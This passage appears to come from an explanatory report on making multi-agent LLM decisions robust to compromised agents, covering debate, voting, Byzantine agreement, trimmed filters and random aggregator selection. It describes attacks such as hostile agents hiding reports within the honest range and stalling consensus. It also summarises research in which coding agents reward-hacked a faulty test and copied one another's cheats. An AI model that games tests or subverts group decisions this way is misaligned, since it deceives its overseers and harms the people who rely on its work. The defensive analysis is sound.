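This equals p whenever q equals p. So debate leaves the agent's belief in the right answer unchanged on average, though that belief may rise or fall in any one debate. Mathematicians call such a process a martingale.

The condition that q equals p holds at the start if all the agents run on the same model and read one another's answers. More importantly, the theorem assumes that agents only count answers and never judge the reasons for them. This excludes the main way discussion could help, for example when one agent points out an arithmetic error that the others can verify. The theorem therefore describes agents that can't tell good arguments from bad ones. The small models in the experiment behaved almost like this, since their average accuracy stayed nearly flat from round to round.

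Debate can make the group worse even if each agent stays equally accurate. Before the debate, the agents make different arithmetic mistakes, and the vote corrects them. If they then copy one another, they make the same mistakes, and the final vote would be about as accurate as a single agent.

Choi and colleagues tested how much debate could gain by preventing agents that had found the right answer from changing it. This raised the average to between 82% and 84%, but it requires an answer key. Two practical versions made agents more likely to keep or adopt the majority's answer. After two rounds in which every agent read all the others, these versions scored about 76%, which was better than normal debate (73%) but slightly worse than the immediate vote. Both would also help an attacker that already had a majority.

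Choi and colleagues repeated part of the comparison with a larger model, Qwen2.5-32B, and debate scored about the same as the immediate vote. When they gave the smaller agents different roles, such as doctor and psychologist, debate scored up to 84.2% on the medical questions, and the vote scored 82.4%. Differences between agents may therefore make discussion more useful, although this gain is small.

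### Voting or consensus after a discussion

A group that has discussed a question can either vote or continue until enough agents agree. Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues (2025), in *Voting or Consensus?*, compared the two methods using groups of three Llama 3 agents. With the 8-billion-parameter model, consensus scored an average of 2.8 points higher on knowledge questions, and voting scored an average of 13.2 points higher on reasoning questions. Voting's lead on reasoning varied widely, from 0.2 points on questions that required several steps of reasoning to 13.1 on reading comprehension and 26.4 on murder mysteries.

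Kaesberg and colleagues suggest that consensus resists errors and manipulation by a single agent, because several agents have to approve the same statement. That makes sense if the agent is honestly mistaken and can be persuaded. But an agent working for supplier B can refuse to agree, and if the rule requires unanimity, the agent can block the decision or wait until the others give in. The agents in their study were very agreeable. Under approval voting, they often approved every answer, and 59% of the discussions ended without a decision.

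The study also tested a form of blind round, in which every agent drafts its own solution before any interaction, and found that it improved results by up to 3.3%. A second method, which restricted communication between agents while they refined their answers, improved results by up to 7.4%. More rounds of discussion before the vote slightly reduced accuracy.

*L-MAD* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) ran similar tests with groups of three agents, each with a different expert role, on 264 questions about whether a Japanese legal provision supports a given statement.

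| Model | One agent | Vote on three separate answers | Discussion, then vote | Discussion until consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 80.9% | 80.7% | 84.8% | 88.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 89.2% | 90.0% | 85.2% | 88.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 81.6% | 83.0% | 89.4% | 87.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71.9% | 73.1% | 68.5% | 64.5% |

Consensus beat voting with the two larger models but lost to it with the two smaller ones. Nguyen and colleagues think that larger models can correct one another, while smaller ones agree too quickly. With only four models tested, this is at best a plausible pattern.

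In the table, discussion beat the vote on separate answers for two of the four models, which also seems to contradict Choi and colleagues. But the separate answers came from one model without the expert roles, at a setting that allows very little random variation, so the three answers were probably almost identical and voting could correct little. A fairer test would have taken a vote among the three experts before the discussion. Adding agents improved the results and adding rounds made them worse, as in the study by Kaesberg and colleagues.

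Neither study included hostile agents. For a company that expects some, recording the agents' answers before they discuss probably matters more than the choice between voting and consensus.

### Larger groups can reach a different consensus

Testing a small group may not show how a large one will behave. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) had agents play a game in which two randomly chosen agents each pick one of two words and score points if the words match. Each agent remembers its last five encounters. Neither word is correct, but over time the whole group usually settles on one.

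GPT-4o had no initial preference between "White" and "African", but groups of 3 agents settled on "African" 59.9% of the time, rising to 72.0% for groups of 10, 98.1% for groups of 100 and 100% for groups of 1,000. Interaction can also reverse a preference. Individual Llama 3.1 agents preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". The group size at which the outcome became certain ranged from 2 agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words.

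The researchers simulated these groups from each model's recorded choice probabilities, which closely matched direct runs. The game rewards agents only for matching, so it is a poor guide to questions with a right answer, where evidence can counteract the drift. For questions of preference, though, a large group's unanimous choice may be very weak evidence of what a company's agents wanted before they interacted. A corrupted orchestrator could also try several group sizes and keep the one that favors supplier B.

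### Rejected answers can still spread

Experiments in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) suggest that when agents discuss their work openly, a reviewer often rejects bad contributions too late. Vaid gave AI agents programming problems with one faulty test, which correct code could not pass, and told them not to write code just to pass that test. Honest agents could submit correct code that failed, or report the fault.

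Most of the experiments used gpt-5.6-luna, an OpenAI model. When its agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams that shared a record of earlier submissions, 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Agents often copied a cheat even when it was marked as invalid. Adding a note that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance reduced copying only from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of 172 agents that saw a cheat in the record, nearly always marked as rejected, went on to cheat.

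Vaid considers two explanations. The accepted label may act as permission, which agents often mentioned in their written reasoning. The record also shows agents a method that works, and a rejection doesn't remove that information. Seeing an accepted cheat also affected later work. On a new problem with an empty record, 70% of the agents that had seen one cheated, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. The difference mostly disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes.

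In networks of 256 agents, each agent saw the unlabeled work of six neighbors. Of those with a cheating neighbor, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. In smaller teams, one cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat when nobody objected, 12 when one honest agent posted a warning, and 2 when two did. Once the cheat had been accepted into the record, however, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning.

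Models differed widely. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, so the rates may not carry over to purchasing decisions. But the results favor checking a contribution before other agents can read it, because a bad answer that is only kept out of the final count can still influence the rest of the group.

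### Delphi panels made of language models

Language models can fill every role in a Delphi study. In *An LLM-Based Delphi Study to Predict GenAI Evolution* (Bertolotti and Mari, 2025), GPT-4o mini played both the organizer and the experts for five rounds. Bertolotti and Mari repeated the study three times but did not compare its forecasts with real outcomes. They considered the bandwagon effect negligible because the agents did not differ in strength of personality. That is hard to accept, because the agents in the experiments by Vaid and by Ko and colleagues followed one another without any such differences.

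*Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) tests the idea much more thoroughly. Five agents with different expert roles each give an estimate and their reasons. A mediator, also a language model, summarizes the estimates and main arguments without naming the agents, who then revise their answers.

Lorenz and Fritz had panels predict how often various AI agents had succeeded at published cybersecurity tests. Panels running on GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 were off by 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points on average. Using the other agents' average success rate as the prediction gave errors of 12.3 to 20.0 points. These panels answered only once, so the results support averaging blind answers but don't show whether mediation adds accuracy.

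The researchers used two rounds when comparing their panels with human experts. In one comparison, the GPT-5.1 panel differed from a human panel by 5.0 points on average, while two human panels differed from each other by 16.6. Agreement with experts is weaker evidence than agreement with a known answer, but the questions, such as how much AI would help an attacker write malware, had no known answers.

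Mediation made panels look more certain than they should have. Agents with different roles on the same model differed by an average of 2.4 points before mediation and only 0.5 points afterward. But when the same role ran on different models, the difference barely changed, from 4.8 to 4.4 points. Lorenz and Fritz therefore recommend judging uncertainty by the spread of the first-round answers and the disagreement between models. The blind answers are therefore worth keeping even if nobody is trying to manipulate the panel.

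Giving the agents different roles also did little to prevent shared mistakes. On a question about ransom payments, four of the five agents in each panel misread the quantity in the same way. The researchers found the problem by reading the agents' reasoning, and fixed it by rewording the question. They did not test a compromised panelist or mediator. A compromised mediator could mislead panelists as the experimenters did in the false-feedback experiments, and also choose which arguments to repeat.

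### Enforcing a blind round

A company that runs all seven agents can start them separately, give them no shared files or memory, and save each answer before passing anything on. This isn't enough when the agents belong to different owners, because whoever collects the answers could show the early ones to a favored agent. A cryptographic method called commit and reveal removes the need to trust the collector:

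1. Each agent's software combines the agent's name, its answer and a long random number, and computes a hash of them, which is a short digital fingerprint. The agent publishes only the fingerprint.
2. After the deadline, when all the fingerprints are public, each agent publishes its answer and its random number.
3. Anyone can recompute the fingerprints and check that they match.

With a secure hash function, an agent can't find a different answer that matches its published fingerprint. The random number keeps the answer secret, because without it anyone could compute the fingerprints for "A" and "B" and see which one matched. Including the agent's name stops another agent from copying the fingerprint and later the answer.

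An agent can still refuse to reveal its answer. Suppose supplier B controls two agents in a price estimate and commits one to a low number and the other to a high one. It can wait for the honest answers and then reveal only the number that helps it. The company needs a rule for this in advance, such as excluding the agent's owner from future decisions, though this may also exclude an owner whose agent failed to reveal because its computer crashed. The method also can't stop agents from sending each other private messages before the deadline.

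A blind round also can't make agents independent if they share a model or have agreed on their answers beforehand. Seven copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes even when they answer separately. Supplier B's two agents don't need to talk during the round, because both were already instructed to recommend B, and B still wins by four votes to three. But because they can't see the other answers, they can't respond to whichever rival is ahead or choose a number just moderate enough to survive trimming.

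A blind round also gives little protection if only the answers after the discussion count. In the three-agent example, the agents answered blind first, and supplier B still got almost the price it wanted. The company shouldn't ignore the discussion completely, because the one agent that found the incident report needs a way to tell the others. It could let the blind result stand unless the discussion produces a fact that someone has checked against its source. If the group changes its answer without such a fact, a person should look at which agent started the change.

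## Reaching agreement when some agents may do anything

Commit and reveal works only if every agent sees the same fingerprints. Supplier B's agent could send one fingerprint to some agents and a different one to others. The honest agents would then count different ballots. A trusted program that collects the answers and publishes one list prevents this, but whoever corrupts that program controls the result. If the agents' owners don't all trust the same program, the agents have to agree on the list among themselves.

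Pease, Shostak and Lamport (1980), in *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults*, worked out when computers can reach agreement even if some of them fail in arbitrary ways. Lamport recalls in a later note on the paper that, until then, people generally assumed a system of three processors could tolerate one being faulty. Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982), in *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, retold the problem as a story about generals who surround a city and must agree on a plan by messenger, although some of them are traitors.

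### One liar among three agents

Suppose three agents must place an order. A lead agent tells agents 2 and 3 which supplier to use, and those two then tell each other what they heard. At most one of the three lies. The honest receivers should always choose the same supplier, and if the lead is honest, it should be the one the lead named.

First suppose that the lead is honest and says "A" to agents 2 and 3, but agent 3 lies and tells agent 2 that the lead said "B". Agent 2 must still order from A, because the lead is honest.

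Now suppose the lead is the liar. It says "A" to agent 2 and "B" to agent 3, and agent 3 truthfully passes on what it heard. Agent 2 has received the same messages as before, so it must again order from A. By the same reasoning, agent 3 must order from B, so the two honest agents place different orders.

Further messages don't help, because the liar can keep both stories consistent. Pease and colleagues proved that no procedure works for three agents, even with unlimited rounds. Lamport and colleagues give the informal argument above, but they warn that such reasoning often leads to mistakes in this field and refer readers to the earlier proof.

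The result extends to larger groups. Suppose some procedure let six agents tolerate two liars. Three agents could then use it, each playing two of the six parts. One liar among the three would control only two parts, so the three agents would tolerate one liar, which is impossible. In general, a group that must tolerate f Byzantine agents needs at least 3f + 1 members.

Four agents can reach agreement even if one of them lies. One agent, the lead, sends an order to the other three, and each of them tells the other two what it heard. Each receiver then follows the majority of the three versions it holds, or a default if there is no majority. If a receiver lies, each of the other two still holds two correct versions out of three. If the lead lies, all three receivers are honest, so they hold the same three versions and reach the same result.

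To hold a vote, each agent takes a turn as lead and sends its own answer. Every honest agent ends up with the same list of answers and applies the same rule to it, such as a majority or a median. Tolerating f liars takes f + 1 rounds. With seven agents and two liars, this method needs 156 messages per answer, or 1,092 in all. Ordinary software can relay the messages, so they add no calls to a language model.

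### Quorums for seven agents

Many later protocols need fewer messages. They accept an answer once it has a quorum, a set number of matching votes. For seven agents, two of which may be Byzantine, the quorum should be five.

With a quorum of six, the two Byzantine agents could block every decision by staying silent. A quorum of four is too small. Suppose two honest agents vote for A, two vote for B, and the fifth honest agent is slow to answer. The Byzantine agents tell the first pair they vote for A and the second pair they vote for B. Each pair sees four matching votes, so the group has made two contradictory decisions.

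With a quorum of five, this can't happen. Any two sets of five agents out of seven share at least 5 + 5 − 7 = 3 members, and at most two of those are Byzantine. At least one shared member is therefore honest and voted only once, so both sets must have voted for the same answer.

If up to f of n agents may do anything, the quorum size q must be larger than (n + f)/2, so that any two quorums share at least one honest agent. It must also be no larger than n − f, so that the honest agents can form a quorum alone. Both conditions can hold only if n is greater than 3f.

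| Agents | Byzantine agents tolerated | Quorum | Members two quorums must share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 6 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| 7 | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| 10 | 3 | 7 | 4 |

In the software example, a quorum of five would keep supplier B from winning with four votes to A's three. The company would make no decision and could investigate further. But B's two agents could also block A if even one of the five honest agents didn't vote for it.

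### Signatures and tamper-proof counters

The three-agent argument works because a liar can misreport what another agent said. Digital signatures prevent this. Agent 3 can't forge an order from the lead, and if the lead signs both "A" and "B", agents 2 and 3 can compare the two messages and see that the lead lied.

Lamport and colleagues show that when agents sign their messages, the honest ones can agree on what a lead said however many of the others lie. A majority vote still needs an honest majority, so tolerating f Byzantine agents takes a group of 2f + 1, down from 3f + 1 without signatures. Seven agents can then tolerate three Byzantine ones instead of two.

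This improvement depends on a deadline by which every honest message arrives. Without one, an agent can't tell a silent liar from a slow honest agent, so it has to decide before hearing from everyone. The overlap argument then applies again, and the group needs 3f + 1 members even with signatures. Language-model agents may take seconds or hours to answer, so a short deadline would exclude honest agents and a long one would delay every decision.

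A tamper-proof counter can remove the need for the larger group. It is a small piece of trusted hardware that numbers each agent's messages in sequence and never reuses a number. An agent can't send two different votes under the same number, so two quorums need to share only one member, honest or not. Five agents with a quorum of three can then tolerate two Byzantine ones, since any two quorums share at least 3 + 3 − 5 = 1 member. However, everyone has to trust the maker of the hardware, and the counter doesn't stop an agent from telling everyone the same lie.

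### What the honest agents can count on

As long as no more than f agents are Byzantine, these protocols guarantee that all honest agents reach the same result, and that if all honest agents started with the same answer, that answer is the result. The result can still be wrong. Lamport and colleagues point out that if a faulty sensor supplies a meaningless reading, the protocol only ensures that every computer uses the same meaningless reading.

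If the seven purchasing agents used such a protocol to agree on the list of ballots, all five honest agents would count the same list and find that B had won by four to three.

Lamport and colleagues argue that a few traitors can swing a majority vote only when the loyal generals are almost evenly divided, and that neither decision could then be called bad. This is reasonable if the votes are the only evidence. But honest agents may be evenly divided about whether B's software can restore files overnight, and one answer is still wrong.

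Engineers designed these protocols for computers that run the same program on the same input, so all the working machines produce the same output. Language models often give different answers to the same question. In *Certifiable Semantic Agreement Among LLM Agents*, Xu, Ounis and colleagues (2026) had groups of ten GPT-4o mini agents, two of them hostile, judge whether evidence supported 50 claims about climate. The eight honest agents were unanimous on only 40% of the claims, partly because they had different instructions, such as to be skeptical or concise. The guarantee about unanimous answers did not apply to the other 60%.

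On one claim, five honest agents found the evidence insufficient and three thought it supported the claim. The two hostile agents also voted "support", which tied the vote at five each, and the protocol's fixed order for breaking ties put "support" first. The group then issued a certificate with five valid signatures for the wrong answer.

Xu, Ounis and colleagues required 2f + 1 = 5 signatures in a group of ten agents with f = 2. A quorum of 2f + 1 is large enough only when the group has exactly 3f + 1 members, and the formula above gives seven for this group. Their protocol ensured by other means that all honest agents saw the same votes, so those agents still agreed, but on a minority's view.

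To be sure that the winning answer had the most support among honest agents, the company must require a lead of more than f votes. Xu, Ounis and colleagues found that when a lead of three was required, the group decided 72% of claims, down from 90%. When the hostile agents saw the honest answers before voting, the share fell from 92% to 64%. Requiring a lead of one vote would have prevented the tie-break attack and lowered the share by at most two percentage points, but it does not guarantee in general that the winning answer had the most honest support.

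### Discarding extreme reports

If the answers are numbers, the agents can approach agreement step by step. Suppose at most f agents are hostile. In each round, every agent collects all the numbers, discards the f highest and the f lowest, and averages the rest. Any number from a hostile agent that remains must lie within the range of the honest ones. If one remains, at most f − 1 of the discarded numbers came from hostile agents, so the f highest include at least one honest number, and so do the f lowest.

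Suppose five honest agents price the software at 96, 98, 100, 102 and 104 thousand dollars, and supplier B's two agents both say 200. The plain average is about 129. The filter discards 96, 98 and the two 200s, which leaves an average of 102.

B's agents don't need such an extreme number. If both say 104, the filter discards 96, 98 and two of the three 104s, and the result is again 102, the highest that any pair of reports from them could produce. Reports within the honest range are therefore just as effective an attack here, and they don't look suspicious.

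Hostile agents can also send different numbers to different agents. If B's agents send 104 to some honest agents and 96 to the others, the first group moves to 102 and the second to 98. The gap between the honest agents still shrinks from 8 to 4, and more rounds shrink it further.

With only three agents, B's agent can prevent agreement forever by sending the other two different numbers. Suppose the two honest agents start at 96 and 104, and in every round B's agent sends 90 to the first and 130 to the second. After each honest agent discards the highest and lowest of the three numbers it has, the first is still at 96 and the second is still at 104.

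An answer that consists of several numbers has no single highest or lowest value. A common substitute for the median is the geometric median, the point z with the smallest total distance to the reports x₁ to xₙ:

|z − x₁| + |z − x₂| + … + |z − xₙ|

Suppose five honest agents score a proposal for accuracy and relevance as (14, 16), (16, 14), (16, 16), (16, 18) and (18, 16). Two hostile agents give it (0, 0). The average falls from (16, 16) to about (11.4, 11.4), but the geometric median falls only to about (15.4, 15.4). If the hostile agents give (14, 14) instead, the geometric median moves by the same amount, because it depends on the direction of their reports from it, not on their distance. Some honest agents gave scores of 14, so this attack too is hard to notice.

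### Language models that try to agree

*Can AI Agents Agree?* tested whether language models can reach agreement by talking, without a fixed rule for updating their answers. In groups of 4, 8 or 16 agents, all running on Qwen3-8B or Qwen3-14B, each agent started with a random number from 0 to 50. The agents had up to 50 rounds to agree on one of the starting numbers, and they had no reason to prefer any of them.

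With no hostile agents, only 41.6% of 600 runs ended in valid agreement. The larger model succeeded in 67.4% of runs and the smaller in 15.8%. Groups of four agents succeeded in 46.6% of runs, and groups of 16 in 33.3%. Just mentioning in the instructions that hostile agents might be present lowered the larger model's success rate from 75.4% to 59.1%. A simple program could have solved this version of the task in one round by having every agent adopt the lowest starting number.

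The researchers then added one to four hostile agents to eight honest ones running on Qwen3-14B, with 25 runs for each group size. The groups agreed less often, mostly because they ran out of time, and they rarely settled on an invalid number. But the hostile agents were told to prevent agreement, not to promote a number, so the rarity of invalid results is weak evidence that they couldn't have steered the group. Ending the discussion required votes from two thirds of all agents, so when four hostile agents voted to continue, a single hesitant honest agent was enough to prevent a decision. If the company keeps its current supplier until the agents agree, that supplier may only need to stall the discussion to keep the company's business.

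Language models can agree very quickly in other settings. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026), agents met in pairs and tried to pick the same name from a list. With six models, the agents settled on a name within 50 interactions, the earliest point the test could detect. For the five models with full records, the agents matched in all of the first 20 interactions, always by picking the first name in the list. When each agent saw the list in its own order, those five models needed 75 to 129 interactions to settle. Much of the speed therefore came from a shared habit of picking the first name.

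Agents that refused to change could also overturn an established name. In two of the twelve models, they needed to make up only 20% of the group, well below the share a Byzantine protocol can tolerate. Five models required 30% or more, and in two the name survived every attack.

In *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, Anand and Pappas (2026) added the trimming filter to a similar number game. Fifteen honest agents ran on a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, and saw only the proposals from the previous round. Ordinary software discarded the highest and lowest numbers before the model saw them. Across 30 trials for each number of hostile agents, the unfiltered groups agreed less often as that number grew, even when agreement was theoretically possible. With the filter, they agreed in about 100% of trials.

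However, the attack was close to ideal for the filter. Some hostile agents pushed toward 0 and the others toward 50, so discarding the highest and lowest numbers removed all of theirs. The hostile agents also didn't know about the filter. Anand and Pappas acknowledge that an attacker could evade it by sending numbers inside the honest agents' range. The test counted agreement on any number as a success, so it doesn't show how far an attacker could have shifted the result.

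### Deciding whom to trust

If the answers aren't numbers, agents need another way to decide which reports to ignore. *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (2025) proposes CP-WBFT, a protocol that gives more weight to confident agents. Lee and colleagues tested it against a hostile agent that gave wrong answers and always reported 100% confidence.

They compared it with their own method, Self-Anchored Consensus, in which each agent scores the others' answers itself. The agent then discards up to F of the lowest-scoring answers, but only those it scores below its own, and uses the rest to revise its answer.

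In one test, seven agents answered 30 commonsense questions over six rounds, with F = 3. Four ran on GPT-5, two ran on the weaker GPT-4o, and one was hostile. All seven could exchange messages. The agents' average accuracy fell from 69.0% to 14.3% under CP-WBFT, but began and ended at 69.5% under Self-Anchored Consensus. These averages include the hostile agent, which was always wrong. The honest agents alone ended at about 17% under CP-WBFT and 81% under Self-Anchored Consensus.

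A single agent that lied about its confidence was therefore enough to ruin the answers of six honest ones, four of which ran on a strong model. But Self-Anchored Consensus mainly kept the discussion from making answers worse. A majority vote after the six rounds was right 83.3% of the time, about as often as a single GPT-5 agent before the discussion. The method also needs 91 model calls per question for seven agents, while an immediate vote needs seven.

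Another test gave competition mathematics problems to four honest agents running on GPT-5.6-sol and three hostile ones. Before discussion, the honest agents were right on every problem, so an immediate majority vote would have scored 100% and discussion could not improve the result. After discussion, a majority of the honest agents was right on 93.3% of problems with Self-Anchored Consensus and on 10% with CP-WBFT.

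Lee and colleagues note that their method can fail when an agent is confident in its own mistake and gives low scores to correct answers. They tested only one kind of hostile behavior. An attacker that wrote answers to get high scores from the other agents might do much more damage.

### Choosing an answer without a leader

Some agreement systems have a leader propose one answer, which the others accept or reject. A hostile leader can waste a round, and even an honest one may get a mediocre answer accepted when a better one is available. *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (Jo and Park, 2025) avoids these problems with a leaderless system called DecentLLMs. Worker agents answer separately, and evaluator agents score every answer from 0 to 20 on each of five criteria, such as whether it invents facts. The system takes the geometric median of each answer's scores and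 selects the answer with the best result.

DecentLLMs scored 71% on 100 difficult exam questions, with up to nine workers running on small Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models. Jo and Park estimated that leader-based voting would score 64% with a two-thirds quorum and 50% with a simple majority. They didn't run those votes but assumed that the leader always proposed the worst answer that could still win, which makes the comparison too favorable to their system. The evaluators also ran on much stronger models than the workers, including Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and might have done better by answering the questions themselves.

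To test resistance to attack, Jo and Park took a single question with eight honest evaluators and added hostile ones, which gave full marks to a hostile worker's answer and zero to all the others. The system chose a correct answer with up to six hostile evaluators. With seven, it chose the hostile worker's answer, even though the eight honest evaluators were still the majority.

Seven reports out of 15 can't move a geometric median arbitrarily far, but they can change a ranking when honest scores vary. The published scores suggest that a simpler rule, the ordinary median of the evaluators' total scores, would have put two correct answers first, with 66 points out of 100, compared with 39 for the hostile one. The hostile answers in this study were easy to spot because they contained advertisements and altered numbers.

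### Choosing f

None of these experiments tested hostile agents that tell different agents different things, which is what makes the one-third limit necessary. Signatures and careful message handling can prevent much of this, so the tests may still resemble a well-built system. Deciding how many hostile agents the system should tolerate is harder.

A designer has to choose f, the number of Byzantine agents to tolerate, without knowing how many agents an attacker controls. A group of seven can tolerate two Byzantine agents, and tolerating each additional one requires three more agents in the group. Anand and Pappas found that groups still agreed when f was set too high. With the filter set for six Byzantine agents and zero, two or four actually present, the groups agreed in all ten trials of each case. But even with no Byzantine agents present, the filter discarded 12 numbers in a group of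 15, which would almost certainly include the number from a lone agent with better information.

The limit f also gives little protection when the agents share a model or a data source, because one flaw can then compromise more than f of them at once.

Lee and colleagues' definition counts honest mistakes toward f, which creates a further problem. If seven honest agents are each right 70% of the time, independently, three or more are wrong on 35% of questions, so they would regularly exceed a limit of two even with no attacker. It makes more sense for f to count only agents that break the rules. The protocol then gives everyone the same list of answers, and a voting or pooling rule deals with the mistakes.

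### Text has no highest or lowest value

A filter for text could convert each answer into numbers that represent its meaning and discard the answers furthest from the center. Xu, Ounis and colleagues tested such a filter on hostile agents that gave the same verdict as most honest agents but corrupted the reasoning, for example by widening a claim's scope without saying so.

In a pilot with 80 honest texts and 40 attacks, the typical honest text was 0.53 radians from the center, and one in ten was more than 0.99 away. For each kind of attack, the typical distance was between 0.58 and 0.85. A filter loose enough to keep nine tenths of the honest texts would therefore have let through at least half of each kind of attack.

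A larger test used 200 attacks and 400 honest texts. When the filter based on meaning was set to reject 5% of the honest texts, it caught at most 8% of any kind of attack. A much simpler filter, which measured how many words a text shared with most of the others, caught 38% to 80%. However, the attackers hadn't prepared for the word filter specifically, and they could probably evade it by copying the honest agents' vocabulary. The word filter would also tend to reject the one agent that had found the incident report, because its text would contain words that no other agent used.

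A stricter answer format helped more. In a small test, it cut the variation among honest answers about twentyfold, while the attacks stood out as much as before. A company can therefore ask its agents for short separate fields, such as the supplier, the price and the restore time, and have them agree on each one. It still has to check that the agreed fields fit together, because majorities on separate questions can contradict one another, as in the doctrinal paradox.

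## Choosing the aggregator at random and rotating it

An attacker who knows in advance which agent will make the decision knows which agent to corrupt. Choosing that agent by lottery can keep the attacker from knowing. In the simplest version, the company draws one of the seven purchasing agents' ballots at random and buys from the supplier named on it. Economists call this rule random dictatorship.

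No agent can gain by lying about its favorite supplier when the company draws one ballot at random and follows it. If the company draws another agent's ballot, the lie changes nothing. If it draws the liar's ballot, it buys from a supplier that the liar likes less than its true favorite.

### What a random draw costs

Gibbard (1977), in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, showed that when agents submit full rankings, every strategyproof rule is a lottery over rules of two kinds. Either only one agent's ballot counts, or only two fixed options can win. The company could use the second kind by drawing two suppliers at random and holding a majority vote between them, but if it drew the two worst, it would have to buy from one of them. Suppose the company also requires that an option never win if every agent ranks the same other option above it. With three or more options,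 this leaves only random dictatorship, though some agents may be more likely to be selected than others. Gibbard considered all these lotteries "grossly defective" as ways for a community to decide.

Random dictatorship ignores compromises. Suppose four agents prefer A, three prefer B, and all seven consider C almost as good as their favorite. C can never win, because no agent ranks it first. *Weak Strategyproofness in Randomized Social Choice* (2024) mentions this problem and the large variance of the results, since the same ballots can produce different winners.

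On questions of fact, the draw also loses the accuracy gained by combining answers. The table compares the draw's accuracy with the earlier figures for majority voting, where each honest agent is right 70% of the time.

| Compromised agents out of seven | Majority vote is right | One random ballot is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 87.4% | 70% |
| 1 | 74.4% | 60% |
| 2 | 52.8% | 50% |
| 3 | 24.0% | 40% |
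| 4 | 0% | 30% |

The random draw does better than the vote only when three or more agents are compromised. *The Consensus Trap* reports the same pattern in real answers from Llama 4 Scout. When three of five agents were ordered to give a particular wrong answer, a single response drawn at random was right 45.9% of the time, while a vote of 40 responses in the same proportions was right 27.0% of the time. When those agents received a confident hint instead of an order, the vote was 1.9 points better than the single response. Random dictatorship is still subject to the majority barrier, since it picks the wrong answer more often than not when most agents are compromised.

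An attacker can also improve its odds by registering extra identities. Supplier B runs two of the seven agents, so the chance that one of them is selected as aggregator is 29%. If B registers three more, it runs five of ten, and the chance rises to 50%.

### One aggregator or a committee

The company can also pick an agent at random to act as aggregator, which reads the other agents' answers and decides. Suppose 20% of a large population of agents is compromised. A single random aggregator then has a 20% chance of being compromised. If the company picks a new one for each of ten decisions, the chance that at least one is compromised is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%.

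If the company drew one aggregator and kept it for all ten decisions, the attacker would still control two decisions on average, but would have a 20% chance of controlling all ten. With a new draw for each decision, that chance is about one in ten million.

Rotation therefore suits decisions that the company makes often and can easily reverse, such as the order in which to answer support requests. If one aggregator makes a bad decision, the next will probably be honest and can correct it. Rotation is dangerous when a single bad decision does lasting harm. If each of ten successive aggregators can delete the company's old backups, a compromised one will almost certainly get the chance to do so.

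Decisions like that need a committee. If the company draws 15 agents and they decide by majority, an attacker needs eight of them to control the vote alone. With 20% of the population compromised, the chance of this is

Σ C(15, k) · 0.2ᵏ · 0.8¹⁵⁻ᵏ, with k running from 8 to 15,

which is about 0.4%. The protection weakens quickly as the attacker's share grows:

| Size of committee | 20% compromised | 30% compromised | 40% compromised |
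|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 30% | 40% |
| 5 | 5.8% | 16.3% | 31.7% |
| 15 | 0.4% | 5.0% | 21.3% |
| 25 | 0.04% | 1.7% | 15.4% |

These figures count only committees in which compromised agents have a majority by themselves. Compromised agents can also win when honest agents make mistakes. If 20% of the population always votes for the same wrong answer and honest agents are right 70% of the time, a committee of 15 is right only 68% of the time. If honest agents are right 90% of the time, the committee is right 97% of the time. A committee is therefore a good defense mainly when its honest members are reliable.

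Even a small risk adds up over many decisions. A company that draws a new committee of 15 for each of 1,000 decisions has a 98.6% chance of getting at least one committee with a compromised majority. It could save money by using small committees for routine matters and much larger ones for the few decisions it can't undo.

This arithmetic holds only if the attacker has to corrupt agents one by one. Choosing the aggregator at random doesn't protect against a flaw that all the agents share, because any agent chosen will have it.

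### Drawing lots without a trusted party

Nobody should be able to predict or influence the result of the lottery, and attackers must not be able to compromise the chosen agent once they know which one it is.

A company that runs all seven agents can use an ordinary random number generator, but the company still has to stop a corrupted orchestrator from repeating the draw until B's agent is chosen and recording only the last attempt. If the agents have different owners who don't trust one another, the agents have to produce the random number together.

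*Mechanisms that play a game, not toss a coin* (2023) suggests that each agent name a whole number. The agents add the numbers, divide by the number of agents, and use the remainder to pick the agent whose favorite wins. If even one agent chooses its number at random and the others can't react to it, every agent has an equal chance of being picked.

But an agent that hears the other numbers before naming its own can control the choice. Suppose the agents are numbered 0 to 6, supplier B's agent is number 5, and the other six name numbers that add up to 16. Dividing 16 by 7 leaves a remainder of 2. If B's agent speaks last, it can say 3, which raises the remainder to 5 and makes it the aggregator.

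Commit and reveal forces every agent to choose its number before it sees the others. An agent can still refuse to reveal its number when the result would be unfavorable. Suppose B controls two of the seven agents and a refusal leads to a fresh draw among the same seven. B's chance of having one of its agents chosen as aggregator rises from 29% to 49%, because it gets a second attempt whenever the first one fails. Excluding all of B's agents from the second draw removes this advantage, provided the company knows which agents are B's.

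*Collective Coin Flipping, Robust Voting Schemes and Minima of Banzhaf Values* (Ben-Or and Linial, 1985) studies how well a group can flip a coin when some members cheat. It introduces a model in which every message is public, cryptography doesn't help, and cheating members can wait to hear the honest ones before they speak in each round. *Fault-Tolerant Leader Election and Collective Coin-Flipping in the Full Information Model* (Dodis, 2006) explains the main results.

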